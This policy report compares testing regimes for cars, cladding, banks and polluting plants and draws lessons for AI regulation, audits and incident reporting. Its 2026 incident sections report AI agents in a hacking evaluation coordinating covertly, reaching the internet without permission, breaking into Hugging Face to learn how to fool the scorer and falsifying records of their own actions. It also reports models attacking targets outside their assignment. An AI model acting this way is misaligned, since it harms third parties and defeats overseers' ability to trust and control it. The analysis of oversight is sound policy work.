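A legal minimum protects people whom a rating can't, such as a passenger who didn't choose the car or a buyer who only looks at the price. Ratings are better at encouraging companies to exceed the minimum. For AI, a regulator could use both approaches by requiring a few precautions and publishing the results of a harder common test.

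### The side of the car that IIHS tested

The small overlap test at first covered only the driver's side. In 2016, IIHS ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

In the worst performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger's door opened. The RAV4 and one other model had visibly different reinforcement on the two sides. Two models that looked symmetrical also did much worse on the untested side, so an inspector could not have found the problem without another crash test.

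Seven cars are a small sample, and the differences in two of them were small enough to be chance. The manufacturers also had a decent reason to fix the driver's side first, since the passenger seat is often empty and IIHS had encouraged that order if it meant improving more models sooner. The result is still a clear example of manufacturers concentrating on what was tested.

In the older test, by contrast, both SUVs that IIHS tried also did well on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks this is because countries that drive on the left run a similar test with the driver on the other side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to strengthen both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Similarly, an AI developer that had to pass different tests in Washington, Brussels and London would find it harder to get by with preparing for just one, although it would have to pay for three sets of tests.

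IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that the institute required an acceptable result for its top award from the 2018 model year. The gap between the two sides was fairly easy to close once someone had looked for it, and by 2023 nearly every car was rated good on both.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The panels on the tower's outside walls had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, repeats the earlier finding that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

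Builders could fix the panels to a wall with rivets, or fold them into trays called cassettes and hang them on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms for the manufacturer, Arconic. The cassettes, which were the form used on Grenfell Tower, did far worse. Arconic didn't give the cassette result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), the company that certified the panels in 2008. In 2014 Arconic sent the BBA certificate to the cladding contractor to support using the panels on the tower.

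Arconic also relied on tests of other products. In 1997 a laboratory tested a similar panel with a different kind of polyethylene and coating, and stated that the results applied only to the specimens it tested. In 2006 Arconic's British sales representative warned senior colleagues that the company was misleading the market. He admitted that it had given customers certificates for products other than those it was selling, to see if that would keep them happy. The Inquiry concluded that Arconic knew it could not rely on those tests.

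Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, used a different method. British guidance generally kept combustible insulation off tall buildings. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that a manufacturer could get around this by passing a large fire test of a complete wall. Celotex failed its first attempt in 2014. It passed the second after adding fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards to the wall and hiding them behind thinner cladding panels. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* reports that neither the laboratory's report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards.

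Celotex's product manager at the time told the Inquiry that this had been "dishonest," according to Building. Celotex points out that in 2018 it commissioned a test of the wall as originally described, without the extra boards, and the wall met the criteria. This is a fair point about the insulation, but customers in 2014 relied on a test of a different wall. Even an honest pass would have applied only to the combination of materials tested, and Grenfell Tower had different panels. Kingspan, which made a small part of the tower's insulation, knows of no wall with those panels that has passed.

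AI developers could easily make both mistakes. A developer might test one version of a model and release another, or a company might assume that a model is safe in its own product because it passed its tests with the original developer's filters in place.

People often describe Grenfell as a failure of testing, but several different failures contributed:

| What failed | How it failed |
|---|---|
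| The test | Official guidance accepted a rating from small tests that said little about how a whole wall would burn |
| The manufacturers | Arconic withheld a bad result, and Celotex hid part of what it tested |
| The laboratory | Its report on the Celotex wall left out the boards |
| The certifier | The BBA didn't check the manufacturers' claims carefully enough |
| The government | It saw panels with this kind of core burn violently in a 2001 test, but didn't publish the result or tighten its guidance |

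A better test would have fixed only the first failure. It is less clear whether anyone at the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, knew about the boards. Two Celotex witnesses had "no doubt" that the official in charge did, but he denied it. The laboratory could have avoided the question by dismantling and photographing every wall it tested.

The government's failure might have been the easiest to fix, because it needed only to publish a result it already had. If the results of a prescribed test are confidential, builders or customers may rely on a product that officials have reason to doubt. Certificates can make the problem worse by reassuring buyers who never see the evidence. The Inquiry notes that certificates had become a powerful marketing tool.

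Three current or former Arconic employees in France and Germany also made the investigation afterwards harder by refusing to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts disclosure to foreign proceedings. Police eventually obtained many of the documents. A country that regulates foreign AI developers could avoid some of this trouble by requiring complete test records before it allows a sale.

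### Bank stress tests

Every year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It gives the banks a scenario, such as one with high unemployment and falling house prices, and runs data about their loans and investments through its own models. It publishes the results and uses them to help set each bank's capital requirement. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders rather than lenders have at stake, and it absorbs losses.

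The test therefore combines disclosure with a required result, but a bank that does badly has to hold more capital rather than close. Suppose a bank's capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets and would fall to 8.5% in the scenario. The drop of 3.5 points becomes a buffer on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%, so the bank needs about 8% (ignoring a further amount for dividends). A bank that would lose 5 points needs about 9.5%. An AI rule could similarly require stronger safeguards for each higher range of scores, instead of setting a single cutoff for banning release.

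The Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its models until 2018, and added some equations and worked examples from 2019, according to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of research on the subject. The main reason for keeping the details secret is that banks could exploit the models' mistakes. Suppose the model assumes that office loans would lose 8% and warehouse loans 5%, when both would really lose 7%. A bank that knows this can move $20 billion from offices to warehouses and cut its projected losses by $600 million without becoming any safer. If every bank does the same, they will all be overexposed to the loans whose losses the model underestimates.

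There is little direct evidence of how banks would respond to fully published models, because the Federal Reserve had never published them in full. The theoretical paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) finds that revealing the model leads to gaming, but that secrecy can deter banks from making useful investments for fear of failing the test.

Suppose a loan to a new factory would earn a bank $2 million, but the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the secret model will rate the loan as very risky, which would cost the bank $10 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so the bank won't lend, even if the loan is sound. If the regulator made the test easier and cut the chance to 10%, the expected cost would fall to $1 million and the bank would lend, but the easier test would also let some bad loans through. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can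 still be better, for example when capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

Inadequate AI safety could cause extreme harm, which weakens the case for revealing a test for dangerous capabilities. But secrecy would have a similar drawback. A developer that didn't know which biology questions would count against its model might remove a lot of harmless knowledge that medical researchers need.

### Publishing the models

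American banks wanted more openness, and in December 2024 industry groups sued the Federal Reserve for a greater say in how it designs its stress tests. The Fed had already announced that it would make changes. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency and the lack of "any meaningful appeals process," according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. There is also a scientific case for publishing the models. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* argues that little is known about their accuracy and that secrecy prevents anyone else from checking it.

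In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress-test models and invite comments. It finished the reform on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now seek public comment every year on its scenarios and any major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, so a bank that lost 3 points in one year's test and 4 in the next would need a buffer of 3.5 points. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make capital requirements about half as volatile without materially changing the total.

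The dissenter, Michael Barr, thinks the reform will significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese financial news report by 鲍, says that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Every large bank passed in 2026, and they then paid shareholders a record total. A test that every bank passes gives a regulator little new information, though the banks may simply be strong.

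Averaging the results seems sensible because one odd result shouldn't swing a bank's requirement, but it would also delay the response to a sudden real increase in risk. Publishing the scenarios and models in advance is riskier because banks could game the test. The Federal Reserve could judge this risk more easily by keeping one extra scenario secret and comparing the results. If banks did much better on the published scenarios than on the secret one, that would be evidence of gaming.

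An American regulator that blocked a valuable AI model because of a secret test should expect a similar lawsuit. It could prepare by letting an independent expert review the test on developers' behalf.

While revising its stress test, the Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models. But FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Fed left existing capital requirements in place until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. An AI regulator that found faults in a benchmark could likewise keep existing safeguards in force while it fixed the questions.

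Even a well-designed scenario may leave out the risk that later causes a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It hadn't yet been through the Federal Reserve's stress test, and passing the 2022 test would have shown little about its ability to withstand rising rates, because that scenario assumed that rates stayed very low.

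### How the four compare

| | Did the test resemble real use? | Did it change over time? | Who ran it? | Did anyone check in the field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Poorly until 2017, better since, but not for plug-in hybrids | Slowly; the old test lasted until the gap exceeded a third | Manufacturers, under official rules | Yes, from drivers' records and now fuel meters |
| Crash ratings | Fairly well, for particular kinds of crash | Yes, with harder tests in 2012 and 2017 | IIHS | Yes, from crash records |
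| Cladding | Often not; the tested panel or wall differed from the real one | Too slowly, despite warnings | Laboratories that manufacturers paid | Hardly, until buildings burned |
| Bank stress tests | Only if the next crisis resembles the scenario | Yes, with new scenarios every year | The Federal Reserve, with data from the banks | Only when a real crisis comes |

Crash ratings have the best record of the four tests. They are also the only one where an organisation independent of the manufacturers ran the test, made it harder when most cars passed, and then counted deaths. They had no legal pass mark, so their success can't be due to one. The emissions test had legal force, and it might have worked much better if officials had measured cars on the road from the start.

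AI regulators would find it hard to copy the last step, because even for a common kind of accident, a clear answer requires data on hundreds of deaths. If 500 drivers died in poor-rated cars and 440 died in good-rated cars, with the same number of frontal crashes in each group, that 12% difference would only just be statistically significant.

The lack of an agreed physical measure is a problem here too. The ICCT could subtract laboratory emissions from road emissions because both were in grams, but a score of 50% on a biology test doesn't correspond to any quantity an inspector could measure after the model's release.

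For some risks, a regulator could choose something that can be measured both in tests and in real use. Suppose an AI agent takes 20 forbidden actions in 100,000 test tasks and 60 in 100,000 tasks for customers, a gap of 200%. If the test limit was 30, the regulator could lower it to 10 for the developer's next model, assuming the real rate would again be three times the test rate. The European Commission is due to publish a similar correction for cars, which would tighten a manufacturer's future emission limits if the gap between its test and real-world emissions grew. Such a correction would remove most of the reward for gaming the test, but for AI it depends on the developer's monitoring catching the forbidden actions. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, because a developer can see what a user asks but not what the user later does in a laboratory.

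## Case reports: the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI developers revealed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of these incidents from the developers, a victim or journalists, and none of the disclosures is known to have resulted from a legal duty.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When authorities knew | When the public knew | How it came out |
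|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | By 16 July, but not whose agents they were | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Voluntary reports by both companies |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Voluntary report by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | – | – | Early September | Press (Reuters) |
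| OpenAI agents get into an Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September | – | Report to the government; legal basis unclear |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | – | – | September | Confirmation by Google |

(Dashes mark unconfirmed dates.)

The Hugging Face break-in became public within days because the victim caught it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The other incidents took roughly three months or more to become public. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and may have been prompted by it, though the timing could be a coincidence.

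These are only a few cases, and most of the details come from the companies involved. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the table doesn't show which company is safest.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found one another on an improvised message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

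In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The account gave other companies an early warning of what such models could do, but OpenAI didn't mention that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before. Three days later, Helen Toner of CSET said OpenAI should share "far more details", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*.

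OpenAI published much more on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They advised that it didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the affected system offline.
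- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents were online again and had rebuilt the message board.
- **19 July:** A new alert started the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on those missed signals. A regulator would probably have learned more from the decision of 27 June than from anything in the July post, but the decision took 60 days to become public. OpenAI may still have been working out what had happened in July, so leaving the decision out of the post doesn't prove that it was hiding anything.

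OpenAI also let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said the agents were after the test's solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive. OpenAI partly agreed in its August summary, which said that most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

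The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so the report can't establish whether staff should have stopped the June run. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the period under review began on 26 June, so it didn't include the signs from May.

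### Why California's law did not require a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German website incidents either.

The gap was partly deliberate. Before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Because of the narrower categories, the attack didn't count as a reportable loss of control.

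The attack arguably should have counted under the category for deceptive models. The official spoke 16 days before the detailed reports came out, and those reports describe agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found some falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply, probably successfully, that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not its staff, and that the falsified records did little to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

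A duty to report within 15 days would have been useful only if it had covered the warning signs:

| If the 15 days ran from | The report would be due |
|---|---|
| Late May, when a team saw the message board | About 10 June, a month before the attack |
| 27 June, when staff let the run continue | 12 July, during the attack |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face | 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public anyway |

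Developers see many small signs of misbehaviour in tests, and a duty to report all of them could make the important ones harder to notice. A report in June would also have been confidential, so it would have helped only if someone at the state office had understood what the message board meant. The leaders of OpenAI's own response in July missed the board's significance.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report another May incident, involving the software service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The article suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the Act's reporting duty is uncertain, and argues for reading the law more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

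### Whether a required test could have helped

The Hugging Face attack happened during a dangerous-capability test that ran without the system-level safeguards OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. A law that made developers run more of these tests, with safeguards off and strong elicitation, would create more opportunities for the same accident unless it also required them to contain the agents.

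The choice of questions also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the agents looking for ways to cheat were usually those that had been given an impossible task by mistake. Faulty questions in a coding benchmark make its scores misleading, but in a hacking test they can also give a capable agent a reason to break out. A regulator that prescribed such a test would have to check that every task had a solution, or let the agent give up safely.

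Requiring a precaution looks more promising than requiring a score. For example, a rule could make developers stop all related runs when an agent gets online without permission, and restart only after fixing the cause. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May. OpenAI did stop in early July, but about a day after the tests resumed, the agents got online again through a previously unknown weakness. A stopping rule might have delayed the attack without preventing it. Running the tests on computers with no internet connection would be safer, though developers would first have to copy in all the software the agents need.

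Anthropic's incidents make a stronger case for a simple rule. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured evaluations. Before each test, an inspector with a checklist could have checked whether the agents could reach real organisations. That might well have caught the mistake, but only if someone had thought to include that check.

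Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local while running for Congress that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. His claim is a guess, like any claim about what a different rule would have prevented. The vetoed bill's ban applied to releases, so it probably would not have stopped an internal test. Its yearly audits might have exposed weak containment, but only if the auditors had looked at the right system in time.

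### Tests before release

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. It did so by compromising software that the targets relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

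Britain has no frontier AI law, and none of the laws described earlier set a limit for this test. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the institute published its result on 28 September. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but it isn't clear how much the institute's result influenced that decision.

The right limit is also unclear. A 10% limit would have blocked Astra, at least with its filters off, and allowed Sol. But Sol agents took part in the real attack on Hugging Face, although the unreleased model did most of the damage. At a rate of 6.3%, a developer running 10,000 agents would expect about 630 attacks.

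Agents can also influence one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but went along because they thought it would help the group. A test that runs each agent separately would miss this, and the usual statistics for estimating rare failures assume that agents fail independently.

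OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a test affecting a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI relied on its own test and judgement, and no known law required the test or a particular result. The case shows that a developer can give up a valuable release without a legal pass mark, but not how often developers see similar results and release anyway.

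### The problem with waiting for a release

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also shows a gap in California's law. If a developer finds something so alarming that it never releases the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report on that model.

The same gap applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Although it was capable enough to break into another company, it was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would never have needed a system card or a release test.

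Rules tied to release can still produce useful warnings. In June, METR reported an unusually high rate of cheating in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and described misbehaviour inside OpenAI. But METR had no power to make OpenAI change how it ran its tests, and readers of the evaluation could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

Tying a legal duty to a model's release is convenient because the release is public and developers already prepare a system card for it. But safety staff are under the most pressure to finish at that point, so they may only rush through an added requirement. The rule can also give staff the impression that a model is harmless until customers can use it, even though the company may have been using it for months.

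Moving the deadline to the start of internal use would catch some dangers sooner, but would make the rush worse. Companies would also resist revealing unannounced products. And the start of internal use is hard to define for a model that changes constantly.

A fixed schedule avoids some of these problems. A developer could report every three months on its most capable models, including any it had used internally for more than a set time, and delay publishing commercially sensitive details. California already requires part of this. Large developers must submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a developer could argue that a prototype still under test isn't in "internal use".

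Relying on regular reports also means assuming that tests of the last model are informative about the next one. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and developers keep a safety margin, for instance by having safeguards ready for the models they expect to train in the next six months. But the first message on OpenAI's improvised board appeared on 12 May, and agents broke into Hugging Face's servers 60 days later. A quarterly report covering April to June, filed in mid-July, would have arrived after the attack. Developers would therefore need to send urgent notices between reports, as American mining companies do.

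In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety laws to the period before release. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would apply early enough to cover the attack, and better monitoring might have caught it before 19 July. But OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the run continue. A monitoring rule would also have to specify when a developer must stop after an alert and whom outside the company it must tell.

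## Independent audits and mixed designs

An outside audit is worth little if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports fell by about 80% and the plants polluted less.

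### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured the pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and it could lose the right to audit if it filed false reports.

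But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The pollution board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

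For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

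If the rechecks were independent, an auditor who invented ten readings would have an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none would be rechecked.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. For airborne particles, the two sets of readings looked like this:

| Ordinary system | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
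| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks, so some cheating continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the pollution board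 saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or ordered a plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behavior mainly when it expected the regulator to act.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's pollution board still approved much of the package, including random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, in 2012 and introduced these changes in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

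### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Gujarat's auditors compared a plant's pollution with a government limit. Most proposals for AI audits include no such limit. A compliance audit checks whether the developer kept the promises in its safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether those promises were good enough.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, replaces its framework with a much weaker one and follows it to the letter:

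| What the framework requires | What the company does | Compliance auditor | Adequacy reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biology test before release | Asks Heron 200 questions, with one attempt at each | Complied | One attempt probably understates what Heron can do |
| Filters if the score is above 90% | Heron scores 62%, so the company adds none | Complied | Virologists average 45%, so the threshold is far too high |
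| A senior manager's approval | The head of sales approves the release | Complied | The head of sales has an interest in releasing early |
| Nothing about internal use | Staff use Heron for months before release | Nothing to check | A serious gap |

The compliance audit still has some value because it would catch a company that skipped the test or invented the score. It could also settle some disputes that outsiders can't. When the Midas Project complained that OpenAI's system cards lacked the risk tiers that OpenAI's framework required, an auditor with access to the company's files could have checked whether the tiers existed.

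King, the think-tank researcher who supports the FRONTIER Act, compares the two checks to marking an essay. A marker can quickly see whether the student answered the question, but judging the argument takes more work. A compliance audit is therefore cheaper and needs less expertise, which helps explain why Illinois chose it.

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to National Law Review (2026). The law also sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. An honest audit could therefore give the attorney general grounds for a case, so a company that expects this has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315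 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification, although the auditor verifies compliance with a standard that the company wrote. FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups.

### Judging what is "acceptable"

The FRONTIER Act would use both checks, but only the very largest developers would face an adequacy review. A licensed verifier would judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk, which means a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk.

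Rep. Trahan's office calls this definition "the benchmark for IVO assessment", where an IVO (independent verification organisation) is a licensed verifier. The definition has no tasks or scoring rule, so it isn't a benchmark in the usual sense. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results because each has to estimate the chance of a disaster, whereas under a fixed score limit they would have to reach the same verdict.

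A verifier can consider what a single score leaves out, such as filters, the security of the model's weights and what staff do with the model before release. It can also question a suspiciously good result, as METR did when it considered what a fall in visible misbehaviour would mean. It can drop a faulty test without waiting for a change in the law.

The bill has some protections against a verifier that is too friendly to the company. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the verifier to report at least every six months to the government and the company simultaneously. The verifier must also report within seven days any new information that undermines an earlier approval. The under secretary in charge can order another assessment to reproduce a finding. This resembles the Gujarat rechecks, but it happens only if an official chooses to order it, whereas Gujarat's auditors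 knew that each audit had a 20% chance of being rechecked.

An unfavorable report might have little effect, though. The company must describe how it will respond within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but its penalty clause doesn't mention failing to make a recommended correction. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Without them, the government's strongest power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

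### What auditors would need to see

Compliance audits and adequacy reviews both depend on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
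| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | Progressively less trust, until the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, an auditor might need to examine the inside of the model, how the company trained it, how the company divided its computing power, and records of safety decisions. The auditor might also interview staff. To protect secrets, some of the audit team could go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive documents under a strict confidentiality agreement.

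The difference between the first two levels would have mattered at OpenAI in June 2026. An auditor who only tested the finished model would have learned nothing about the staff's decision to let a hacking test continue after an alert. An auditor who read the incident records and spoke to the people involved might have learned about it, but only if the audit happened at the right time, which is unlikely with yearly visits.

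*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving each conclusion an expiry condition, so that it lapses when the model or its safeguards change in a way that undermines it. A company would then need a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. This seems right for AI, but it would cost much more than a yearly audit.

The absence of the two highest levels is a serious problem for an adequacy review, because an AI auditor who can't rule out deception has to trust that the company handed over the right model and complete records. Grenfell's certifiers made a similar assumption about the panels. Gujarat's inspectors, by contrast, could catch a lying auditor by taking another sample from the same outlet.

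### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a company more continuously by working inside it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedded third-party evaluators the first of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

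An embedded evaluator could learn of an alert on the day it happened and ask why a test was still running. But OpenAI's own staff saw the alert in June, so an evaluator would have helped only if they had judged it differently and been able to tell someone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report on the attack. An evaluator who works under similar terms for a year might be able to disclose very little of what they learned.

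Long contact can also bias evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team every day is at risk of that. Rotating evaluators would help a little, although Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn how the company works.

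These pledges are voluntary, and Anthropic has already dropped one important promise. A law could make them more reliable by letting embedded evaluators report directly to a regulator and requiring the regulator's consent before a company removes an evaluator.

### Competing verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for legislators to write perfect rules. It proposes that the government set the goal and license competing organisations to check whether companies meet it. Verifiers would improve their methods to win business, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

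King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. He expects competition to attract former AI engineers, insurance experts and people from government safety institutes, and to hurt verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers would choose the verifiers. Gujarat's auditors also competed fiercely, and they produced cheap reports with the findings their customers wanted.

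The FRONTIER Act bans payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the under secretary. These measures stop outright bribes, but auditors may still be lenient in the hope of being rehired. Duflo and colleagues point to research that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also argue that rechecks would do little without random assignment of auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers.

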